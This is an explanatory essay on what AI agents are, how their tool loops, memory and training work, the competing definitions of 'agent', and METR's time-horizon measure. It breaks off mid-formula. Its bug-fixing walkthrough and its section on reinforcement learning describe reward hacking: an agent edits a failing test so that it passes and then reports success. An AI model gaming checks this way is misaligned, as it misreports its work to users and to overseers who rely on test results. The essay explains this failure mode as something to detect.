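# AI agents: what the word means, how much work they can do, and what the trends imply for the next two years

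## How a language model becomes an agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, over many steps, to reach a goal someone has given it. A chatbot can explain why a program is broken, while an agent can open the program's files, change them, run the program to test the changes, and repeat until it works. Two well-known agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, started as tools for programmers, and people now use the same technology for research, spreadsheets and office work. People still disagree about exactly what counts as an agent, but engineers mostly mean something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as the programmer Simon Willison put it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025).

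The machinery is simple, and a good deal of what agents do well or badly follows from it.

### From text to action

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that software converts the incoming text (the prompt) into these numbers, the model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Its output is still only text, so a model on its own can write a command to delete a file but can't run it.

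Tool calls close that gap. Along with the user's request, the model receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. To use one, the model writes a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and the inputs. In one of Bolin's examples, the tool is "shell", which runs commands on the user's computer, and the input is a command to print a particular file. A separate, ordinary program reads this request, runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The model can then call another tool, or end the loop by writing the user a message with no tool call.

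The program around the model is called the scaffold, though many companies call it the "harness", and it enforces limits on the model. If the scaffold blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and usually tries something else, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. Developers can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but in Anthropic's toolkit neither cap is on by default.

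An agent's success or failure depends on both its model and its scaffold. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an agent built for a coding benchmark, whose model kept getting file locations wrong after it had moved to a different folder. The engineers stopped the mistakes without retraining the model, by changing the tool to accept only complete file paths. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task agents can complete (their "time horizon"), tries out scaffolds on a small practice set before it scores a new model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

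### One bug, step by step

Anthropic illustrates the loop with a request to fix the failing tests for auth.ts, a file that here handles logins. A software test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks whether the result is correct. The first fix works in Anthropic's version, but the version below adds a failed attempt because failed attempts are the main reason to have a loop.

1. The model calls for the tests. The scaffold runs them and returns the output: three failures.
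2. The model asks for auth.ts and the test file, and the scaffold returns their contents.
3. The model finds a faulty line, edits it and runs the tests again. Two pass. The third fails with a new error: a login should last 3,600 seconds, and it lasts 3.6.
4. A factor of a thousand suggests that someone confused seconds with milliseconds. The model searches for the function that sets the timer and finds that it does expect milliseconds.
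5. The model makes a second edit to convert the units and reruns the tests. All three pass.
6. The model writes a message describing the change. There is no tool call in it, so the loop ends.

Nobody could have scripted step 4, because the error message didn't exist until step 3. Anthropic's engineers call such feedback "ground truth" from the environment and consider it crucial for an agent to get it at every step. Here the wrong first repair added two rounds, one to search and one to edit and retest.

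At step 4, the model could instead conclude that the test is wrong and edit it to expect 3.6 seconds. All three tests would then pass and the agent would report success, but the site would log people out almost as soon as they arrived. If the job continued, the agent would build other features around the wrong timer, and the test results would not reveal the original mistake.

An agent can get much better at long tasks just by noticing its own mistakes more often. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches a mistake. Its chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected mistakes is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and that chance rises to about 90%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent of one another.

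Some mistakes can't be undone even when they are noticed. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* points out that Claude Code can't do this for actions on remote systems, such as a company's live database.

### Context and memory

The prompt gets longer with every round because the instructions, the tool descriptions, each file the agent has read and each error message stay in it. The whole prompt must fit inside the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Anthropic gives a window of one million tokens, very roughly 700,000 English words, for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. An agent may still run out of room, since it may make hundreds of calls and a single command with a long printout can use thousands of tokens.

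The bill grows faster than the prompt because the scaffold resends the whole prompt each round. If each round adds 1,000 tokens and a job takes 200 rounds, the last prompt is 200,000 tokens long, but the scaffold has sent about 20 million tokens in total. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's newer model, so the input for this job would cost about $160. Caching reduces the cost by reusing the computation from the previous round. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million reused tokens, which would bring the input cost down to around $6. Caching works only if the new prompt begins with the old one unchanged. Bolin explains that this is why Codex tends to add a correction at the end rather than change anything earlier.

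As the context window fills, models also become gradually less accurate at recalling what is in it, an effect engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to the models' design, which relates every token to every other, so that *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and partly to training, since models are trained on many more short texts than long ones.

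The standard remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold has the model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. This loses details, and Anthropic warns that they may include instructions from early in the conversation. That is a problem for the jobs people most want to hand over. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

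It helps if an agent can write notes to a file outside the window and read them later. When Anthropic had Claude play Pokémon over thousands of steps, it kept maps, running tallies of its training and records of which attacks worked on which opponents, then used those notes to continue after each reset. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, describes a version for Codex in which the agent keeps notes from one window to the next and can also search earlier windows, including for things it never wrote down. In each case the memory is text. The model itself doesn't change while it works, so anything an agent "learns" on a job is lost unless it is saved to a file.

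Sub-agents are another way around the limit. The main agent hands part of a job to a second copy of the loop, which has its own empty context window. That copy may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. Several sub-agents can work at once, which suits a broad search or a large set of separate repairs. But the main agent receives only the summary, so a confident wrong answer from a sub-agent looks much like a right one.

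### Training on tasks a computer can check

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor agent. Its training data contains many finished programs but far fewer records of people trying a fix, seeing it fail and trying another. Developers give the model this practice through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

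In a simple version, the model tries the same problem sixteen times and an automatic checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. If four attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failed ones less probable. If all sixteen fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

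The method doesn't require example solutions, but it does need a checker that is fast, inexpensive to run and hard to fool, so it suits coding and mathematics best. Code can be run against tests. For many mathematical problems, a computer can compare the model's answer with the correct one, and programs such as Lean can verify each step of a proof written in their formal language. No comparable checker exists for a research plan or a marketing strategy. Human judges are slow and disagree with each other, and a model can learn to please them without doing better work.

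The tests that supply the score when a model is trained on code are also available on the job, where Anthropic observes that agents can use the results to improve their solutions. Developers are now expanding beyond code. OpenAI, for instance, gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments, including work on documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

An agent can also game an automatic checker. A checker that only counted passing tests would have given a full score to the agent that rewrote the test to expect 3.6 seconds. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is common enough that METR has several people review suspicious runs before it publishes a result.

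### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that different models face the same test. AI systems have recently solved several open problems in mathematics, but in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call a list of announced successes "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many problems the systems tried, what the attempts cost or how much help people gave. Their benchmark fixes all three in advance. It has 68 problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Each model gets $300 per problem, the same published scaffold and no human guidance, and it must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. In the first round of tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other models solved none.

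Few benchmarks stay hard for long. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them or show further progress. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, reached this point in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated once AI had solved every problem in it at least once, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Saturation can come suddenly. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar environments, OpenAI reports 17.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.9% for Astra.

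A model can saturate a benchmark without mastering the underlying skill. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have already seen those older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the test. As the account of reinforcement learning above suggests, the tasks that are easiest to score are also the ones models practice most. High scores are therefore real evidence of ability on those tasks, but weaker evidence of ability on others.

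### Public agents in late 2026

The best public agents can now take on software projects that run for days. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, worked for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and coordinated hundreds of sub-agents, at times more than a thousand. Agents can also operate ordinary desktop programs through the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Agents do less well on work that has no automatic checker. Epoch AI gave agents jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the leading models in October averaged 65% on its scoring scheme. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard Epoch sets for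 its employees.

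## What counts as an agent, and how the meaning moved

Some definitions of "agent" describe what is inside a system, and others describe how much work a person can hand to it. The same product often satisfies both, so people can use the word for years without noticing that they mean different things. The first kind of definition is easier to apply because anyone who can read the software can check whether it fits. A good working definition of this kind is a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal, choosing its own next step. This definition leaves out how capable the model is, how much it may do without asking and how long it runs. Most of the trouble with the word comes from including those questions in its meaning.

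### Thermostats and light switches

Computer scientists were using the word "agent" decades before language models. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces it to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and colleagues about programs made of "actors" that follow scripts. The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through ..." and acting on it through effectors, the parts that carry out its actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put this definition first among seven influential ones.

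A thermostat meets the definition because its sensor reads the room temperature and its effector switches the heating on or off. The definition doesn't require learning, planning or more than one rule, so one theory can cover thermostats, robots and chess programs. But it doesn't distinguish a chatbot from Claude Code, since both take something in and produce an effect.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, asked for more. Their "weak notion" of an agent has four properties:

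- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people
- reactivity: it responds in time to changes around it
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal

A thermostat acts on its own and responds to its surroundings, but it can't communicate with other agents and hardly takes the initiative. Under the "stronger notion", researchers also describe or build a system using ideas that normally apply to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

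Talk of goals and beliefs is useful when a system is too complicated to predict from its parts. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent, but it "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler account of how a switch works. A language model repairing software is a good candidate for this kind of description. "It will rerun the tests, because it is trying to make them pass" is a far better prediction than anyone could get by inspecting the model's billions of numbers.

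Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents* (1999), called a thermostat an agent. He also included xbiff, a small program that watched for new email and changed an icon when some arrived. He reserved the word "intelligent" for systems that act flexibly. Having a goal isn't enough, he pointed out, since every ordinary computer procedure has the goal of producing the result its programmer intended. The procedure follows fixed steps, and it fails if the world changes while it is running. It is difficult to stick to a plan while noticing when it has stopped working. The coding agent that fixed the login timer had to do this when its first repair produced a new error.

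### Agency by degrees

By 2023 some researchers were treating agency as a matter of degree instead of applying a yes-or-no test. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. The system can reach a goal without detailed instructions (underspecification). Its actions affect the world without a person in between (directness of impact). It acts as if it were pursuing a particular objective (goal-directedness), and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period (long-term planning).

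Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the results, while a more agentic system does all of this given only the topic. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted and adopts the same four properties.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, defines "agenticness" as how far a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes, with little supervision. They see no clear line between agents and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They break agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution, and say it is distinct from how well a system performs a given task. I doubt their definition keeps the two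 apart, because they measure goal complexity partly by how hard the goal would be for a person and allow it to include reliability and speed. A company could therefore make its product more "agentic" just by switching to a better model.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. They score each from 0 to 5 and build a profile for each system:

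| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On this account, a tool-using model scores one step higher than a 2022 chatbot on three scales and no higher on the fourth. The scores are judgement calls, though. A 3 for goal complexity means a system can break a complex goal into subgoals, and ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacked the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals. The four dimensions were still in use in August 2026, when *Nature* published a version of the framework as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

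Profiles like these describe a system better than a label does, but anyone surveying whether companies use agents still has to choose a cutoff for what counts as an agent.

### Workflows, loops and "independent" work

People who build these systems wanted a dividing line, and Anthropic drew one between workflows and agents in December 2024. In a workflow, language models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The difference is whether a programmer chooses the steps in advance or the model chooses them during the job. For example, a program that always has a model write an outline, checks the outline and then has the model write the document is a workflow. Confusingly, Anthropic calls both designs "agentic systems", so a workflow counts as agentic even though it isn't an agent.

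Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is blurry. In one of its workflow patterns, a central model divides up a task and delegates the parts to other models. No programmer chooses the parts in advance, so the model already directs much of the process. By June 2025 Anthropic was describing a research tool with a similar structure as a "multi-agent system". The software company LangChain counts any system that uses a language model to "decide the control flow of an application" as an agent, according to Bent. A customer-service program in which a model sorts each message into refunds or technical support would be an agent under LangChain's definition but not under Anthropic's.

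Willison's definition, "tools in a loop to achieve a goal", is close to Anthropic's but adds that the loop should end when the goal is met. He considered specifying a goal "set by a user" but decided against it because one model can now set a goal for another. He also left out memory because the prompt and the tools already provide it.

OpenAI publicly describes agents in terms of the customer's experience. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched Operator, a system that controlled a web browser, and defined agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently" (Willison, *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*). The press pack for OpenAI's developer conference that October used almost the same words, which Willison found much too vague. The 2026 version, reported in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), is "systems that independently accomplish tasks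 on your behalf".

A buyer may well care more about independence than about loops. But the definition leaves open how independent a system must be, and a strict reading would exclude Operator, the product it was meant to introduce. Operator often stopped to ask for confirmation, and in OpenAI's own demonstration a person took over to type in the credit card details.

### From Auto-GPT to teams of agents

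In the spring of 2023, programmers began running GPT-4 in loops. The most famous result was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that had the model split a goal into tasks, attempt them and add new ones. It often strayed from the goal or repeated itself, but people still called it an agent because of how it worked. That November, the developer Josh Bickett posted a meme in which a simpleton and a sage both define an agent as "An LLM in a loop with an objective", while the anxious man between them has a large flowchart.

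In 2024 the label spread to systems with much more of the plan written in advance. Bent's examples include a hierarchy of language models for making medical decisions and elaborate prompts for studying trust. In some programming tools, "agent" meant little more than a set of instructions bundled with some tools. Anthropic found that some of its customers used the word to mean a fully autonomous system and others used it to mean a scripted workflow. The periods overlap, since Bent also cites a 2023 pipeline that combined a model with web search and laboratory automation.

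In 2025 developers sold models built for this kind of work. OpenAI's Operator ran on a new model for using computers, although the company warned that it did best on short, repetitive tasks. By August Google was calling Jules, its hosted coding tool, an "asynchronous coding agent", meaning that the user hands over a job and doesn't wait for it to finish. Willison had been avoiding the word "agent" on its own because he found it "infuriatingly vague", but he could accept "asynchronous coding agent".

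Anthropic's research tool had a lead agent that started three to five others to search in parallel. This arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. By late 2026, according to Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5.2, one job could last for days and involve hundreds of sub-agents.

To some extent, "agent" has gone from naming a design to naming an amount of delegated work. "Asynchronous", for example, describes how someone delegates a job rather than how the program does it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire", and that by this standard agents didn't yet work. The day before, Willison had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents". They disagreed less about the technology than about the word, because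 Willison was thinking of coding tools that ran in a loop, which plainly existed.

But the delegation sense is the older of the two. In 1984 Steve Jobs predicted that computers would become "agents", each like "a little person inside that box". Wooldridge and Jennings opened their 1995 paper with an imaginary digital assistant that looks into travel arrangements without being asked. The order of events within 2025 doesn't fit the theory either. Altman talked about independent work in January, Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" in May, and Willison adopted his version in September. Engineers were moving towards defining agents by their design while executives were describing them as workers.

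I think both senses of "agent" have survived while the technology changed. Auto-GPT in 2023 and Claude Code in 2026 both fit Willison's definition, but the same basic loop can now finish work that people would otherwise pay someone to do, so the engineer and the executive can use the word for the same product.

### Goals, capability, autonomy and runtime

When someone calls a system "more agentic", they could mean any of four things:

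- **Goal-directedness** is how far the system adjusts its actions to bring about a particular result.
- **Capability** is how difficult a task it can complete.
- **Autonomy** is how far it may act without a person's approval.
- **Runtime** is how long it works.

These often rise together, but they don't have to. A thermostat reliably pursues its goal but can do almost nothing else. A chatbot may solve a hard mathematics problem in one reply without taking any action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. That agent could run unsupervised all day, while a far more capable agent with many tools might stop to ask for advice.

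Runtime is the most misleading of the four, because a program can run for a long time without doing much work. The xbiff program could watch a mailbox for months, and an agent can keep retrying a failed command. By contrast, Anthropic reports that working in parallel let its research system do more work in less time, cutting the time for complex queries by up to 90%. Runtime also differs from a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long a person would need.

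"Autonomy" is also confusing because researchers use it in at least three ways. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, notes that several later writers build on this definition. In robotics, autonomy commonly means the ability to work for a long time without a human operator. Feng and colleagues use it to mean how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A factory robot that repeats one programmed movement all year has almost no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense but a lot in the robotics sense. Chan and colleagues similarly describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but, in their terms, without agency.

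Attempts to measure goal-directedness separately run into the same problem. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. The second is largely autonomy, so a developer could lower the score by adding an approval button without making the model less goal-directed.

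### Five roles for the user

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlling undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. For AI agents, the framework adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, each defined by the user's role.

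Their example is a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and runs the research. The agent suggests search terms, or summarises a report when asked.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent agree on a plan and divide up the work. The user can take over any part of it.
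3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's preferences and expertise along the way. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent chooses its own sources and data. It comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for something important.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

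The third and fourth levels are the easiest to confuse. A consultant answers an open question, such as what the report should look like, while an approver accepts or rejects a format the agent has already chosen.

Since nothing about the model changes between levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. I think they are right, and that this is the most useful idea in the literature on definitions. A developer can make an excellent agent ask before every step, or let a poor one run unsupervised.

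Their proposed test of autonomy fits the idea badly. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a target score. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. But an agent can need help because its developer built it to ask or because it isn't capable enough, so a better model could move up the scale with no change to its permissions.

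An agent's official level can also differ from its level in practice. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything is effectively an observer, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem. They also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent at the lowest level might be taking orders from a program, with no person involved.

### Five hard cases

Bent's paper offers another definition, which sets three minimum requirements. The system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through several steps, adapting as conditions change. It must also keep track of the state of its environment, including between interactions.

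The table applies the yes-or-no definitions to five hard cases. The definitions are short, so several of the verdicts are debatable. "Wooldridge and Jennings" refers to their weak notion of agency, and the verdicts in the last row apply to the team as a whole.

| Case | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings | Anthropic | Willison | OpenAI | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that makes one web search | Yes | No | Borderline | Borderline | Borderline | No |
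| Fixed pipeline with a model inside | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coding agent that asks before every edit | Yes | Borderline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scheduled background agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Team with no single goal-holder | Yes | Borderline | Yes | No | Borderline | No |

**The chatbot.** If ordinary code runs a search for every question a chatbot gets, the model isn't choosing anything. If the model decides to search, reads the results and could search again, it has all the parts of an agent, even if it searches only once. Many chatbots now work this way, so Willison's definition includes more of them than people expect. Bent treats models with tools as an edge case that depends on what the tools do, and she would exclude this one because a search doesn't change anything in the world. It scores low on Chan and colleagues' scale, which seems the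 most sensible answer because it is an agent doing a trivial job.

Suppose a pipeline reads each incoming invoice, has a model extract the amount, and enters it in the accounts. The customer sees it working independently, so it fits OpenAI's definition of an agent. But a programmer has fixed every step, which matters when something unexpected arrives, such as a credit note instead of an invoice. An agent could look up the original order, while the pipeline would continue with its fixed steps, much like the procedures Wooldridge described in 1999. For routine invoices, the pipeline may still be the better choice, since Anthropic recommends workflows where predictability and consistency matter.

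A **coding agent that asks for permission** reads the files, finds the bug and proposes a repair, then waits for approval. It fits Anthropic's description of an agent, because it chooses its own steps and the description explicitly allows pauses for human feedback. It fails OpenAI's definition only because of the word "independently". If the user switches off the approvals, it becomes an agent under OpenAI's definition, even though the model, the tools and the task stay the same. That is a strong reason to keep autonomy out of the definition and report it separately.

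**The scheduled agent.** Every night at two o'clock, a loop starts, looks for outdated software, prepares updates and leaves them for someone to review. A model decides what to do during each run, which distinguishes the loop from a monthly payroll program that also runs unattended on a schedule. The agent meets Bent's requirement for lasting awareness if it saves notes from one night to the next. As for autonomy, the user is an approver because the agent leaves the updates for review, but would be an observer if it installed them without asking.

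In many teams of agents, one agent holds the goal for the whole team. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent receives the question and assigns parts of it to the others. It is harder to say which agent holds the goal in a case that Wooldridge and Jennings imagined in 1995. Air-traffic control fails in the country of Ruritania, and the systems of neighbouring countries, each with its own responsibilities, negotiate to handle the flights with none of them in charge. It is harder still when a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent, because the two have different target prices and will produce an outcome that neither was aiming for.

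Willison's definition works for each member of such a team but not for the team, which has no single goal to achieve. Russell and Norvig's definition covers the team, but only because it covers nearly everything. Graded accounts don't settle the question either, since we can use them to score the team's planning or its effects without identifying whose goal it is pursuing. It is clearer to call each loop an agent and the team a system, and then to state who set each goal.

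Counting agents doesn't measure how much work they do. The technologist Boris Mann complained in May 2026 that "11 AI agents" is a meaningless phrase, about as informative as saying you have 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs.

### Is the word still worth using?

Bent argues that "agent" has become too diluted to be useful without a new definition. She points to two papers at the same conference that both centred on agents, one about a hierarchy of language models that made medical decisions and the other about agents that learned to play hide and seek by trial and error. Benchmarks for "agents" likewise test different abilities, depending on what their creators assumed an agent was. She also worries that vague terms can spread widely in policy. An advocacy group borrowed "agenticity" from OpenAI and added "agentiality", for how far a system is authorised to represent its user, and people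 in public policy were soon citing it.

Willison came to the opposite conclusion in September 2025. He had once collected 211 definitions on Twitter and had a model sort them into 13 groups, so he had reason to be skeptical. But he noticed that he had begun using the word with other engineers without having to explain it. He limits his claim to people who build software with language models, and accepts that elsewhere the word may still mean a replacement for an employee, the definition he likes least. He argues that a computer, unlike a person, can't take responsibility for a decision. That is a good objection to putting an agent in charge of something, and it would still apply if the model were more capable.

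Later evidence supports Willison about engineers and Bent about nearly everyone else. Lassiter and Bent still found no widely accepted definition in September 2026. One textbook from that year includes "network optimization" in its description of agents, while a research article includes communicating with other agents. Lassiter and Bent also cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what agents could do and when a person needed to take over. Some hesitated to type a request because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go, which the researchers called "prompt gambling". This is better evidence of harm than the two conference papers, because their readers could presumably tell that one was about medicine and the other about hide and seek. But a clearer definition might not have helped these users much, because they needed to know what the agent was allowed to do.

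Willison's definition has a drawback too, because it covers only language models. Bent objects that definitions of this kind ignore the many other agents that AI researchers study, including game-playing programs and robots. That omission would be a problem in a textbook, though it matters little to anybody trying to understand Codex or Claude Code.

As early as 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term, but added that the lack of a definition hardly matters if people are building useful things. The word survived, and it will probably survive the current disagreement over its meaning too. Bent advises stating which properties a system has and to what degree, which people could do without agreeing on a definition. For example, "a coding agent that worked for six hours and asked before installing anything" is clear enough to act on.

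## What a time horizon measures

METR measures each task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, because an agent's runtime is a poor guide to how hard its work is. A 50% time horizon of two hours means METR predicts that the agent will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may need only half an hour.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare. Nobody can say whether 60% on one test is better than 40% on another, and most tests saturate within a few years. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts models from 2019 and 2025 on the same scale. Human time is also a good guide to how hard a task is for models. In the original data, its logarithm explained about 83% of the variation between tasks in the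 models' average success rate.

### Tasks from three seconds to thirty hours

The original suite had 170 tasks, most of them from two existing collections. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and its tasks take people from a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven research problems in machine learning, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR added 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds, to measure older models such as GPT-3, which fail everything longer than a minute.

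Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

- 3 seconds: pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names
- 1 minute: look up a simple fact on Wikipedia
- 9 minutes: find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation
- 56 minutes: work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it
- 8 hours: make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip

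In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Another update in November added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

All 228 tasks are self-contained, and a program scores the results. This makes the test fair to people and agents who have never seen the project, but it also makes the tasks resemble the ones developers use for reinforcement learning. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, wrote in a note for METR (January 2026) that it is hard to make automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, because METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on.

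### Timing the humans

METR pays engineers and security specialists, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. For HCAST, METR recorded their screens throughout to prevent cheating. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

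The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. This gives one very slow person less influence on the result. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

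METR ignores people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records three hours. Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But after METR dropped the failures and the attempts with other problems, only 286 of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks remained. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failures would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%.

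METR treats RE-Bench differently because its tasks have no natural end point. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR counts each task as eight hours long and uses the average human score as the pass mark.

For some tasks METR has no usable human time, perhaps because nobody succeeded, so an expert or a researcher estimates the length instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29%. The share is far higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR had human times for only 5 of 31. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four, so a task listed as eight hours could easily be a four-hour task.

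### Running the agents

METR runs each agent independently six times on each task, down from about eight in the 2025 paper, because an agent may take a different approach each time. Each run has a limit on time and tokens and is scored as a pass or a fail. An agent that completes most of a hard task usually gets no credit, so the time horizon largely ignores partial progress.

Reward hacking could earn an agent credit for hours of work it hadn't done, so METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff reviews to find suspicious runs, and corrects the scores where necessary. In January 2026 it also changed or removed some tasks that were too easy to cheat on.

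### The formula

METR now has a pass rate for each agent on each task. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, but unevenly, because some long tasks are easy for models and some short ones are hard. METR fits a smooth curve to these results, in which the probability of success is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

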